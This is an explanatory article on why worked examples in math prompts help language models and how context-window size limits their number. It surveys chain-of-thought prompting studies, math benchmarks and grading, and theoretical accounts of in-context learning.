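# Worked Examples in Math Prompts: Why They Help Language Models, and How the Context Window Limits Their Number

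## Worked examples, tokens and context windows

A worked example is a solved problem placed before a new problem in a prompt, the text a language model receives. It includes the question, the solution steps and the answer. Research papers also call it a demonstration, an exemplar or a shot. In the early 2020s, researchers began adding a few worked examples to their math prompts because the models of that period scored much higher with them. The amount of text a model could handle at once limited the number of examples, but that capacity has since grown many times over.

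A language model continues text by computing a probability for every possible next piece, selecting one, adding it to the end and repeating. Training sets the model's internal numbers, called weights, which don't change while people use the model. A worked example therefore has no effect on later prompts that don't include it. It affects the output only because each new piece of text depends on everything before it. Researchers use the term in-context learning for a change in a model's behaviour that comes from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights.

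### One question in three prompts

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) illustrated the effect with two small word problems in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A solved problem about tennis balls is the example, and the model has to answer a problem about apples. The table, which shortens the original wording, shows the apple question alone and then with two versions of the example.

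| Form of the prompt | Text before the new question | New question |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | None | A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6. How many are there now? |
| Example with the answer only | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he now? The answer is 11. | The same |
| Example with the steps | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he now? He starts with 5. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. | The same |

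When the example in the prompt gave only the answer, the model in the illustration answered 27, which is wrong. When the example also showed the steps, the model wrote out its own steps (23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9) and got the right answer. The prompts were otherwise identical. One pair of outputs proves little, but on a full test of school math problems, eight examples with steps more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models that Wei and colleagues tried.

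A chain of thought is the series of reasoning steps before a final answer. Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting puts a few worked examples, including their steps, before the question. Zero-shot prompting includes no worked examples, though the prompt may still tell the model to reason step by step. Evaluations usually use 3 to 8 examples, sometimes more, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Many-shot prompting uses dozens to hundreds of examples.

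An experimenter can use the same worked examples for every question. Wei and colleagues wrote eight by hand and used them on four of their five math tests. The alternative is example retrieval, which means choosing examples separately for each question, usually those with the most similar text.

Putting worked examples in a prompt was appealing partly because it took only a handful of written solutions. Training a model to write out its reasoning took a large collection, which was expensive to produce. The same model could also do a different task with a different prompt.

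### Tokens and the context window

Models read and write text in tokens. A token is often a short word or part of a word, and digits and punctuation take tokens too. The tennis-ball problem in its original wording is roughly 70 tokens long with the steps and 45 without them. Competition problems are longer, partly because their solutions use LaTeX, a typesetting language in which a single fraction can take several tokens.

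The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, counting both the prompt and the model's output. The output counts because the model must process the tokens it has already written to produce the next one. If a window holds 4,000 tokens and the worked examples take up 3,500, the new question, the steps and the answer have to fit into the remaining 500. The number of examples that fit is the room left after the question, steps and answer, divided by the length of one example.

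A model that runs out of context stops in the middle of its solution. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes letting A.X K2, a Korean model, write up to its context limit and marking every response that hit the limit as wrong. Under such a rule, including one example too many can make a model fail a problem it would otherwise have solved.

The amount of room an answer needs varies widely. Vals AI's *AIME* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that tests models, lists Claude Opus 4.5 with its long reasoning mode on and off. Turning the mode on raised the model's token use from about 1,310 to about 17,740 per problem, and its accuracy from 76.88% to 95.42%. The prompt was a short instruction and the question, so the model wrote nearly all of those tokens itself. A window of 4,096 tokens, a common size in 2023, would have held less than a quarter of a 17,740-token answer, even with no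 examples in the prompt.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Whether an example helps depends a good deal on what the model already does without one, and that depends on its training.

A base model has learned only to predict text. When Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Worked examples show a base model what kind of text should come next.

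An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow instructions and answer questions. One such model, Tülu 3 405B, responded to the same words with two sentences giving the president's name and his dates in office.

A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. This text, called a reasoning trace, is often thousands of tokens long. Such models arrived in late 2024 and early 2025, and Lambert notes that they no longer needed an instruction in the prompt to think step by step.

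### The tests

Most experiments on worked examples use the same few collections of problems. The easiest is GSM8K, introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). It contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people. Each takes 2 to 8 steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. About 7,500 are for training, and the remaining 1,319 form the test set. Researchers still run the full test set, as in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026), a paper on getting better answers out of small models. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain errors that break them, so the real maximum score may be a little below 100%.

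MATH is much harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. For a rough human comparison, they gave 20 of the problems to university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. The language models of 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%.

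MATH-500 is a subset of the MATH test set. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) created it in *Let's Verify Step by Step* when they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into their training data, because they wanted more problems for training a model that checks solutions. They evaluated on the remaining 500, which they describe as representative. Later researchers adopted this subset, which also takes less compute to run than the full set.

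The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students, who qualify through earlier rounds. *AIME 2026*, the description of a benchmark built from that year's contest, gives the format as 15 problems in three hours, with a whole number from 0 to 999 as the answer to each problem. The two versions each year contain 30 problems in total. According to Vals AI, the median contestant has historically solved between 4 and 6 of the 15.

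The training portions of GSM8K and MATH can also supply worked examples. This is convenient, but if an example nearly duplicates a test problem, the prompt gives the model the solution. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) filtered a pool of problems for overlap with the standard tests and found 67 near-duplicates of MATH-500 problems. A related risk is contamination, the presence of test problems in the model's training data. New contests offer some protection, since a model whose training data ends before the contest cannot have seen its problems. This is one reason researchers keep moving to the latest AIME, and *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, makes this argument for the 2025 edition.

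### How a program marks an answer

All of these tests are marked automatically by a program, which uses a rule called answer extraction to find the final answer in a model's output. In MATH, the final answer is inside a LaTeX command that draws a box around it, and the program compares the contents of the box with the reference answer. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote rules that count equivalent answers, such as 0.5 and 1/2, as the same. Other setups look for a number after the words "The answer is". The program ignores the steps, so a faulty argument that reaches the right number gets full credit.

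For worked examples, the opposite error matters more: a model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong because it put the answer where the grading program does not look. Lambert warns that some changes in the formatting of a prompt can take a model's score from 60% to nearly zero. A worked example shows both the method and the expected format, so if the score rises after examples are added, the model may be doing the mathematics better or only putting its answers where the program can find them. An experiment that does not separate these two effects cannot show why the score rose.

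Chance also affects the scores. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* problems, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model that solves half the problems, it is about 1.4 percentage points on GSM8K, 2.2 on MATH-500 and 9 on the 30 problems of a single year's AIME. Running both prompts on the same problems cancels some of this noise. Vals AI also ran every model eight times on each year's problems, which evens out the variation between attempts but doesn't make up for having only 30 problems. A two-point gain from an extra example could be more than chance on GSM8K, but on one year's AIME it amounts to less than one problem.

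### How close the best models are to full marks

Leading models have little left to gain on these tests. Vals AI has stopped running AIME on new models because scores had come so close to the maximum that the test could no longer be used to tell strong models apart. In its final table, from April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranks first with 98.13% on the 2024 and 2025 problems. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) reported in June that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100% on the 2026 problems and GPT-5.4 scored 99.17%. Stronger models have followed, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which set a record in the autumn on the mathematics index of the research group Epoch AI (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

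GSM8K and MATH are easier than AIME, and some developers now leave them out of their evaluations. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* includes results on AIME 2026 and Apex, a set of 12 problems that the best models of 2025 could not solve, but not on GSM8K or MATH. Researchers now use the two older sets mainly to study smaller models, which still get enough problems wrong for a change in method to affect their scores noticeably.

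The experiments on worked examples therefore measure how a prompt changes a particular model's performance. They do not measure the limit of what AI can do in mathematics, and many of them use models far weaker than the best of their day. If a model already solves 98% of a test, no prompt can add more than two points, however useful its examples might be on harder problems. Testing whether examples help therefore requires comparing the same model's scores with and without them, on a test that leaves room for improvement. For each generation of models since 2020, the question has been whether one more worked example raises accuracy and whether it fits in the context window.

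## Eight worked examples in the prompt (2020–2022)

### GPT-3 and the few-shot setting

Before 2020, people usually got a language model to do a new task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of that task. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and typically took thousands of labelled examples, sometimes hundreds of thousands. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed that a large enough model could often do new tasks without fine-tuning. They put examples of each task in the prompt of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, without changing those weights.

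"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested GPT-3 with prompts that put the new question after a set of examples, separated by line breaks and picked at random from the task's training set for each test question. GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 examples, depending on their length. More examples usually helped, but not always, so where the researchers had spare questions, they tried several numbers of examples and kept the best. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the score rose steadily up to 32 examples per task, where the researchers stopped because more would not reliably fit.

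The results made fine-tuning look optional for many tasks. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 went from 64.3% with no examples to 71.2% with a full prompt, which beat fine-tuned models that also had to answer from memory. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, a single example lowered the score from 76.2% to 72.5%, but many examples raised it to 86.4%. Brown and colleagues suggested that the models needed several examples to recognise the pattern.

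GPT-3 did well on plain arithmetic only when the numbers were small. With the full set of examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit addition right, 80.2% of three-digit additions and 25.5% of four-digit ones. The examples made a large difference to the four-digit additions, where accuracy was 4.0% with no examples and 14.0% with one. GPT-3 solved only 21.3% of problems that combined two operations on one-digit numbers, such as 9 × (7 + 5). A person would probably work out 7 + 5 = 12 first, but the examples in these prompts contained only a question and an answer, so GPT-3 went straight to its final number.

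Competition problems were far harder. With a few-shot prompt, GPT-3 solved 5.2% of the problems in the MATH test by Hendrycks and colleagues. When they had models write a full solution before the answer, accuracy fell. Cobbe and colleagues found the opposite on the easier GSM8K. A 6-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on written solutions solved 20.6% of the test, while the same model fine-tuned to answer directly solved 5.2%. The evidence by the end of 2021 that written steps could help with easier problems therefore came from training on thousands of solutions.

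### Adding steps to the examples

Wei and colleagues put the steps into a few-shot prompt instead. Their eight examples were simple. In one, a grove has 15 trees before some workers arrive and 21 after they leave, and the solution restates the two numbers and subtracts. They compared this prompt with one whose examples gave only the answers. Both prompts contained examples, so the comparison measures what the steps added, but not how the models would have done without examples.

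They used five sets of word problems: GSM8K, SVAMP (1,000 problems with varied structures), ASDiv (2,096 problems), MAWPS (four subsets, from one-step to multi-step problems) and AQuA (254 algebra problems). Because AQuA is multiple choice, its prompt instead had four examples from its own training set. They tested models from five families: Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2, and OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex. The largest GPT-3 model was text-davinci-002, a later version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues presumed that it had 175 billion weights, like the original.

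The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for eight of the models. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Examples with the answer only | Examples with steps | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6% | 46.9% | +31.3 |
| Codex | 19.7% | 63.1% | +43.4 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5% | 14.3% | +7.8 |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
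| UL2 20B | 4.1% | 4.4% | +0.3 |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |

PaLM 540B scored 56.9% on GSM8K, above the previous best of 55%. A fine-tuned GPT-3 had set that record by writing many solutions to each problem, with a second trained model picking the best one. PaLM 540B is about three times as large as GPT-3, so the two systems differ in size as well as method, but PaLM had no training on the task and wrote only one solution per problem.

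All seven models with fewer than 10 billion weights did worse on GSM8K with the steps, although PaLM 8B's loss was about ten problems out of 1,319 and could be chance. The steps they wrote were fluent but illogical. The models also often repeated themselves or never reached an answer that the grading program could find, so format may explain some of the loss. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for a gain at roughly 100 billion weights, although PaLM 62B tripled its score in their own results. The threshold may also explain the earlier result on MATH, since most of the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested had 13 billion weights or fewer.

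One problem shows what the larger models gained. Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces, and the model has to find how many she gets. PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while PaLM 540B converted the 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8. Both prompts contained the same eight examples, none of which involved converting units.

The gain was also much larger on problems that take several steps. On the one-step problems in MAWPS, GPT-3 175B scored 90.9% with answer-only examples and 88.8% with examples that showed the steps. On the multi-step subset, called MultiArith, GPT-3 rose from 33.8% to 91.7%. PaLM 540B stayed at 94.1% on the one-step problems and rose from 42.2% to 94.7% on MultiArith. The worst result for a large model was LaMDA 137B's on AQuA, where showing the steps lowered its accuracy from 25.5% to 20.6%. Each AQuA question has five options, so guessing would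 score about 20%.

Wei and colleagues also checked the reasoning in LaMDA 137B's solutions to GSM8K problems, using 50 solutions with the right answer and 50 with a wrong one. The reasoning was sound in all but one or two of the solutions with the right answer. Of those with a wrong answer, a little under half were nearly right, with a slip in arithmetic, a wrong number in an equation or one missing step. The rest had serious errors, mostly from misunderstanding the question.

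### Three controls

Unlike answer-only examples, examples with steps contain equations. They also lead the model to write more before it answers and put more mathematical text in the prompt. Wei and colleagues changed the examples to test separately whether each difference explains why the steps help. They give the full results only for LaMDA 137B, because queries to GPT-3 and PaLM were limited and expensive.

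| What each example contained | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 29.5% | 40.1% | 43.2% |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3% | 36.7% | 46.6% | 57.9% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 35.1% | 45.9% | 50.1% |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 28.0% | 39.4% | 41.3% |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1% | 30.7% | 38.6% | 43.6% |

Wei and colleagues used examples containing only an equation to test whether the steps helped just because they led the model to write down the calculation. On GSM8K, these examples gave no gain, and they concluded that the problems' wording was too complicated for the model to turn directly into an equation. On the three easier sets, the equation alone produced between about half and nine tenths of the gain, so writing down the calculation seems to explain much of the benefit on short problems.

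A control with dots tested whether the model only needed more computation before answering, since a model does some computation for every token it writes. In the examples, a row of dots replaced the solution steps, with one dot for each character in the equation, and the model wrote dots too. Accuracy stayed at the answer-only level, so that number of extra tokens was not enough to explain the benefit of worked steps. The dots were usually shorter than a full written solution, however, so the control did not match the amount of computation exactly.

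Moving the steps to after the answer is the most informative change. The prompt still contained the eight solutions, so the score should have risen if reading them were enough to help the model use relevant knowledge. It was 6.1%, no better than with answer-only examples. The model had to give its answer before writing any steps, which meant the steps could not affect the answer. So for LaMDA 137B on GSM8K, worked solutions in the prompt helped only when they led the model to write out its own solution first.

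On GSM8K, the controls differ from the answer-only prompt by about one point or less, which is within the range of chance. The 7.8-point gain from the full steps is well outside that range. But LaMDA 137B was a weak model with a small gain, and its results may not fully carry over to PaLM 540B, which gained 39 points.

### Order, author and source of the examples

Earlier work had suggested that small changes to the examples could greatly affect accuracy. Wei and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which reordering the examples changed GPT-3's accuracy at classifying film reviews from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%.

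The order of the examples mattered much less for math problems. Across five random orders of the eight examples, LaMDA 137B's GSM8K score had a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The way the solutions were written mattered more. Two other members of the team wrote their own steps for the same eight problems, and the model scored 15.5% and 17.6% with these, against 14.3% with the original. With a deliberately terse version by the original author, it scored 11.1%. All of these beat the 6.5% of the answer-only prompt, but the gap between the best and worst versions was 6.5 points, nearly as large as the original gain of 7.8 points.

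The source of the examples made little difference. The team drew three random sets of eight from GSM8K's training problems, with solutions written by crowd workers who had no background in machine learning. These sets scored between 12.6% and 12.7%, slightly below the hand-written set, even though they came from the same collection as the test problems. But the team used only examples with at most 60 tokens and two steps, so this was not a test of the most useful examples in GSM8K.

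Wei and colleagues also found that the model could solve problems longer than the examples, though less reliably as length increased, in a toy task that involved joining the last letters of the words in a name. When the examples showed the steps for two-word names only, PaLM 540B got 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names right. With answer-only examples, it failed on both.

Outside arithmetic, who wrote the examples could matter a lot. On a task about whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, LaMDA 137B scored 99.6% with one person's steps and 71.4% with another's. Two members of the team could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that let the model do it perfectly.

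### "Let's think step by step"

If the examples helped mainly by getting the model to write steps, an instruction might have the same effect. Wei and colleagues had not reported any results without examples. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested prompts without examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" and let the model continue.

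Without examples, the model had no pattern to follow for its final answer, so they used a second prompt to get the answer. It contained the question, the reasoning the model had just written and the words "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The grading program took the first number the model wrote after those words as its answer. The table shows their results for text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 that Wei and colleagues had used. Any examples in the prompts came from the same set of eight.

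| Prompt | GSM8K | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, no instruction to reason | 10.4% | 17.7% |
| 2 examples, answer only | 15.6% | 33.7% |
| 8 examples, answer only | 15.6% | 33.8% |
| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | 40.7% | 78.7% |
| 2 examples with steps | 41.3% | 84.8% |
| 8 examples with steps | 48.7% | 93.0% |
| 8 examples with steps, plus the instruction | 51.5% | 92.8% |

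On GSM8K, adding a one-sentence instruction to the plain question improved accuracy by about four fifths as much as adding eight worked examples. The instruction also did far better than eight answer-only examples. PaLM 540B followed the same pattern, scoring 12.5% with the plain question, 43.0% with the instruction and 56.9% with eight worked examples. The gap between the instruction and the worked examples narrowed when PaLM 540B wrote many solutions to each problem and the most common answer counted. It then scored 70.1% with the instruction and 74.4% with the examples.

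These results fit the control in which the steps came after the answer. Both suggest that large models could already do much of this reasoning and that the prompt mostly had to get them to write it out. Examples still gave an advantage of 8 points on GPT-3 and 14 on PaLM, too large to be due to chance on a test of this size. Part of that advantage may have come from showing the model how a solution begins and ends. Kojima and colleagues noticed that with the instruction alone, GPT-3 sometimes only rephrased the question, and at other times reached the right answer but kept going and changed it to a wrong one.

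The wording of the instruction mattered too. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 sentences on MultiArith, and "Let's think step by step" did best at 78.7%. "Let's think" scored 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, about the same as no instruction. An instruction was easier to write than eight examples, but not necessarily more reliable.

Worked examples had to suit the test, and unsuitable ones did worse than a good instruction with no examples. When Kojima and colleagues put examples from a multiple-choice test of common sense before MultiArith problems, accuracy was 27.0%, compared with 88.2% with proper math examples and 78.7% with the instruction alone. The same mismatched examples did less damage on AQuA, where accuracy was 31.9%, compared with 39.0% with matching examples and 33.5% with the instruction alone. AQuA is also multiple-choice, so the model was apparently learning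 much of the form of the answer from the examples.

At the time, worked examples seemed to be the stronger method and the instruction an easier substitute. *A Survey of Deep Learning for Mathematical Reasoning* (2022) describes most of the research that followed as attempts to improve few-shot prompts by selecting better examples or writing better steps. The ranking later reversed for strong models, and *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that prompts without examples can beat prompts with them.

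### Why eight, and whether more would have helped

Wei and colleagues used eight examples because their input limit was 1,024 tokens, half of GPT-3's original window. Splitting that limit evenly among the eight would give each example 128 tokens and leave none for the new question. Nobody had shown that eight was the best number.

They did vary the number of examples on five tests with LaMDA 137B, and examples with steps generally kept their lead over answer-only examples. In preliminary experiments, they also increased the answer-only examples from 8 to 16, which did not come close to making up for the missing steps. Kojima and colleagues also found no gain on GSM8K from adding answer-only examples, as GPT-3 scored 15.6% with both two and eight.

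When the examples included steps, adding more of them improved accuracy, but most of the gain came from the first two. On GSM8K, two worked examples raised GPT-3's accuracy from 10.4% to 41.3%, and the next six added 7.4 points. On MultiArith, accuracy was 84.8% with two examples, 89.2% and 90.5% with two different sets of four, and 93.0% with all eight. Kojima and colleagues ran each of these prompts only once, but accuracy on both tests was still rising at eight examples.

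Sixteen worked examples would not have fit into 1,024 tokens. The tennis-ball problem with its steps is roughly 70 tokens long, and sixteen examples of that length would have needed about 1,120. Without the steps, each example would be about 45 tokens long, and sixteen would take up about 720.

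## Why more worked examples were expected to help (2022–2024)

Two questions about worked examples are easily confused: why a model solves more problems when it writes out its steps, and why showing it examples of steps helps when a short instruction can also get it to write them. Only the second is relevant to how many examples to put in a prompt.

### What writing the steps does

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes every token through the same fixed number of layers, however hard the problem is. When a model writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back and run it through all the layers again. For example, a model that has to work out 9 × (7 + 5) and writes 9 × 12 has only one multiplication left to do.

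Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a version of this for arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations. They used arithmetic in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that every number could be a single token. Assuming a conjecture about the limits of parallel computation that most specialists believe, they showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot give the answers directly for inputs of every length unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. A transformer that writes out one operation at a time can handle arithmetic expressions of any length with five layers and a fixed width. Feng and colleagues also trained small transformers on such tasks. Those that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those that wrote steps learned to produce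 whole solutions.

The result concerns long inputs, and a model may well be able to solve a short school problem without writing any steps. Feng and colleagues also chose not to study which prompt gets a model to write steps. "Let's think step by step" and eight worked examples both do, and the proof gives no reason to prefer either.

### The argument for more examples

More worked examples were expected to help for two reasons. A prompt often leaves it unclear what kind of text should come next, and each example gives further evidence of the kind of solution the user wants, including its length and ending. An example may also show a method that the new question needs, such as converting units before dividing.

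A handful of examples may be enough to show what a solution looks like, but covering many methods takes more. If one problem in twenty needs a particular method, eight examples picked at random have about a 34% chance of including at least one that uses it, and fifty have about a 92% chance. The model would still have to recognise the relevant example and apply its method.

In 2022, GPT-3's accuracy on word problems was still rising at eight examples, which gave some reason to expect that more would help. In *Fewer is More*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) started from the observation that adding short worked examples can improve a model's reasoning, and looked for ways to fit as many useful ones as possible into the prompt.

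The argument also drew on an analogy with how people learn. Beginners often learn more from reading worked solutions than from trying to solve the same problems unaided, which is one reason textbooks put solved problems before exercises. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, still compare a well-ordered prompt to a textbook. But a model, unlike a student, keeps nothing from one prompt to the next. The research on students also gives reason for caution, because guidance that helps beginners can hold back people who already know the material.

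### The model as a Bayesian reasoner

A more formal version of the argument treats the model as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates it with evidence. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) first applied this idea to in-context learning. A document is usually about one subject, so a model learns to predict text better by inferring the subject. A set of examples resembles a document whose subject is a task, and the model infers that task. However, on an artificial dataset that Xie and colleagues built, models sometimes did better with no examples than with a few.

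In *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended the account to examples with steps. In their model, a task is a hidden description of how problems and solutions arise, such as "solve an arithmetic problem, showing each step". The training text consists of documents, each containing many examples of a single task.

They proved that a model that had learned such text perfectly would respond to a prompt as if it worked out how probable each task is given the examples, predicted an answer under each task, and averaged those predictions, giving more weight to the more probable tasks. The proof is about the model's output, so it doesn't require the model to go through these steps explicitly.

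Real models fall short of this for two reasons. They may not know which task the prompt calls for, which causes what Hu and colleagues call the prompting error. They have also learned their training text imperfectly, which causes the pretraining error (pretraining is the initial training on predicting text). In slightly simplified notation, the main theorem puts this limit on the total:

error ≤ C · H · b · W · e^(−λn) / (δ · √π) + pretraining error

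| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| error | How far the model's probabilities for the final answer are from those of a solver who knows the task. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two agree. |
| n | Number of worked examples in the prompt |
| λ | How easy it is to tell the right task from the wrong ones. It is a lower limit on the squared Hellinger distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much two probability distributions differ, between whole examples of the right task and whole examples of any wrong task. |
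| H | Number of steps in each example, counting the answer |
| b | Upper limit on the gap between the model's log-probability for any next step and the true one |
| W | Number of wrong tasks, meaning those that lead to different answers |
| π | Probability of the right task before the model has seen any examples |
| δ | Probability that the limit fails because of an unlucky set of examples |
| e, C | The constant 2.718… and another fixed number |

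Adding an example changes only n, which is in the exponent, so the first term shrinks exponentially. If λ is 0.1, each extra example cuts that term by about 10%, and seven extra examples cut it by about half. The pretraining error does not shrink this way.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The training text must have the structure described above and must include the right task. The number of possible tasks is finite, and every wrong task differs from the right one by at least λ. The examples are correct, independent random draws from the right task, and the new question comes from the same source. Hu and colleagues relax some of these conditions in further results that allow, for instance, infinitely many tasks or a somewhat different kind of question. Still, eight examples that a researcher wrote by hand do not meet the condition of being random draws.

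The exponential rate also depends on the assumptions. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes another analysis in which the upper limit on the error is inversely proportional to the length of the context. Doubling the length would then halve the limit, a much slower improvement than exponential decay.

Hu and colleagues tested their predictions on small transformers trained from scratch on numerical tasks. The error fell exponentially up to about 20 examples when the models imitated a small neural network, and up to about 65 when they imitated a decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no tests. It then levelled off, which the researchers attributed to the pretraining error. On the decision trees, examples with steps reduced the error faster, but by 100 examples the models that saw only answers had caught up. Because the researchers generated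 the training data to match their own assumptions, these tests support the mathematics more than the idea that GPT-3 works this way.

### A small calculation

A toy case shows how quickly this kind of evidence builds up. Suppose a model has only two candidate tasks, one right and one wrong, and the odds of the right one start at 1 to 9. Each example is three times as likely under the right task as under the wrong one, so it triples the odds. Suppose the model solves 60% of problems when doing the right task and 10% when doing the wrong one.

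| Examples | Odds of the right task | Probability of the right task | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 35% |
| 4 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 55% |
| 8 | 729 to 1 | 99.9% | 59.9% |
| 16 | 4,782,969 to 1 | over 99.9999% | 60.0% |

The first four examples add 40 points, the next four add about 5, and the eight after that add less than a tenth of a point. The argument for more examples therefore implies that accuracy will plateau, because once the model has nearly identified the task, another example adds almost no information. The 40% of problems it still gets wrong correspond to the pretraining error, which more examples cannot remove.

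GPT-3's results on GSM8K follow a similar curve, with most of the gain coming from the first two worked examples. This is only weak evidence for the theory, because almost any explanation that involves diminishing returns would fit such a curve.

The starting odds matter as much as the examples. If an instruction or extra training had already raised those odds to 9 to 1, the toy model would score 55% with no examples, and examples could add only 5 points.

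The calculation covers only how examples help the model recognise the task. If examples also taught the model new methods, accuracy could keep rising after it had recognised the task.

### Examples with invalid steps

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested how much the reasoning in the examples mattered. They took lightly edited versions of the eight examples by Wei and colleagues and rewrote the reasoning by hand so that it no longer led to the answer. They kept the questions, the opening restatement of the facts and the correct final answers.

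In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version finds that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 10 to 35 to get 45, and then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

Other versions scrambled the valid steps or replaced them with steps about something else. The irrelevant version pairs the question about chocolates with a calculation of how long Patricia's hair needs to be, which has different numbers and a final answer of 21. The table gives accuracy on 800 GSM8K problems. Text-davinci-003 is an improved version of text-davinci-002, and Flan-PaLM is PaLM with further training that included arithmetic problems with written steps.

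| Steps in the examples | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, answer only | 15.4% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 21.8% |
| Valid | 48.5% | 54.5% | 37.0% | 63.8% |
| Invalid | 39.5% | 51.5% | 31.8% | 64.4% |
| Scrambled | 23.1% | 31.0% | 24.1% | 64.2% |
| Irrelevant | 11.0% | 16.2% | 16.4% | 64.5% |

Wang and colleagues describe the invalid examples as keeping 80–90% or more of the performance, comparing the total score with invalid examples to the total score with valid ones. Text-davinci-002 kept 24.1 of the 33.1 points that valid steps had added to the answer-only score, or about 73%. The share was about 76% for PaLM and 92% for text-davinci-003. Text-davinci-002 did better with valid examples, solving 134 problems only with them and 62 only with the invalid ones, a difference too large to be chance.

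When text-davinci-002 got the right answer after reading invalid examples, its own steps were almost always sound. It had copied the practice of writing steps but not the faulty reasoning. But after it read irrelevant examples, 15 of the 20 solutions that Wang and colleagues checked had nothing to do with the question, and many were about stock subjects such as cats and dogs.

Wang and colleagues concluded that the models had mostly learned to reason in pretraining, and that the examples mainly showed them to write their output as ordered steps relevant to the question. This fits the control experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which the gain disappeared when the steps came after the answer. It also fits the Flan-PaLM results, since a model that has already learned to write out steps for arithmetic has little to gain from good examples of them.

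The result gives mixed support to the argument for more examples. It fits the idea that examples show what kind of solution is wanted, but a few examples can do that. Examples seem less likely to supply a method, since steps that don't lead to the answer can hardly teach one. But GSM8K needs only basic arithmetic, which these models could already do. Wang and colleagues warned against concluding that models cannot learn to reason from a prompt, and called for tests on tasks that models know less about. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023) followed up with prompts that included both valid and invalid solutions.

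Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, on questions that did not reveal the task. They gave it equations such as "London − Lagos", in which each city stood for its longitude, so the answer was −3. Each prompt had ten examples. GPT-4 scored 59.5% when the examples gave only the answers and 81.5% when they explained the method in full. It scored 2.5% when the steps consisted of true but useless facts about a city's population, and 80% when the steps also stated both longitudes after those facts.

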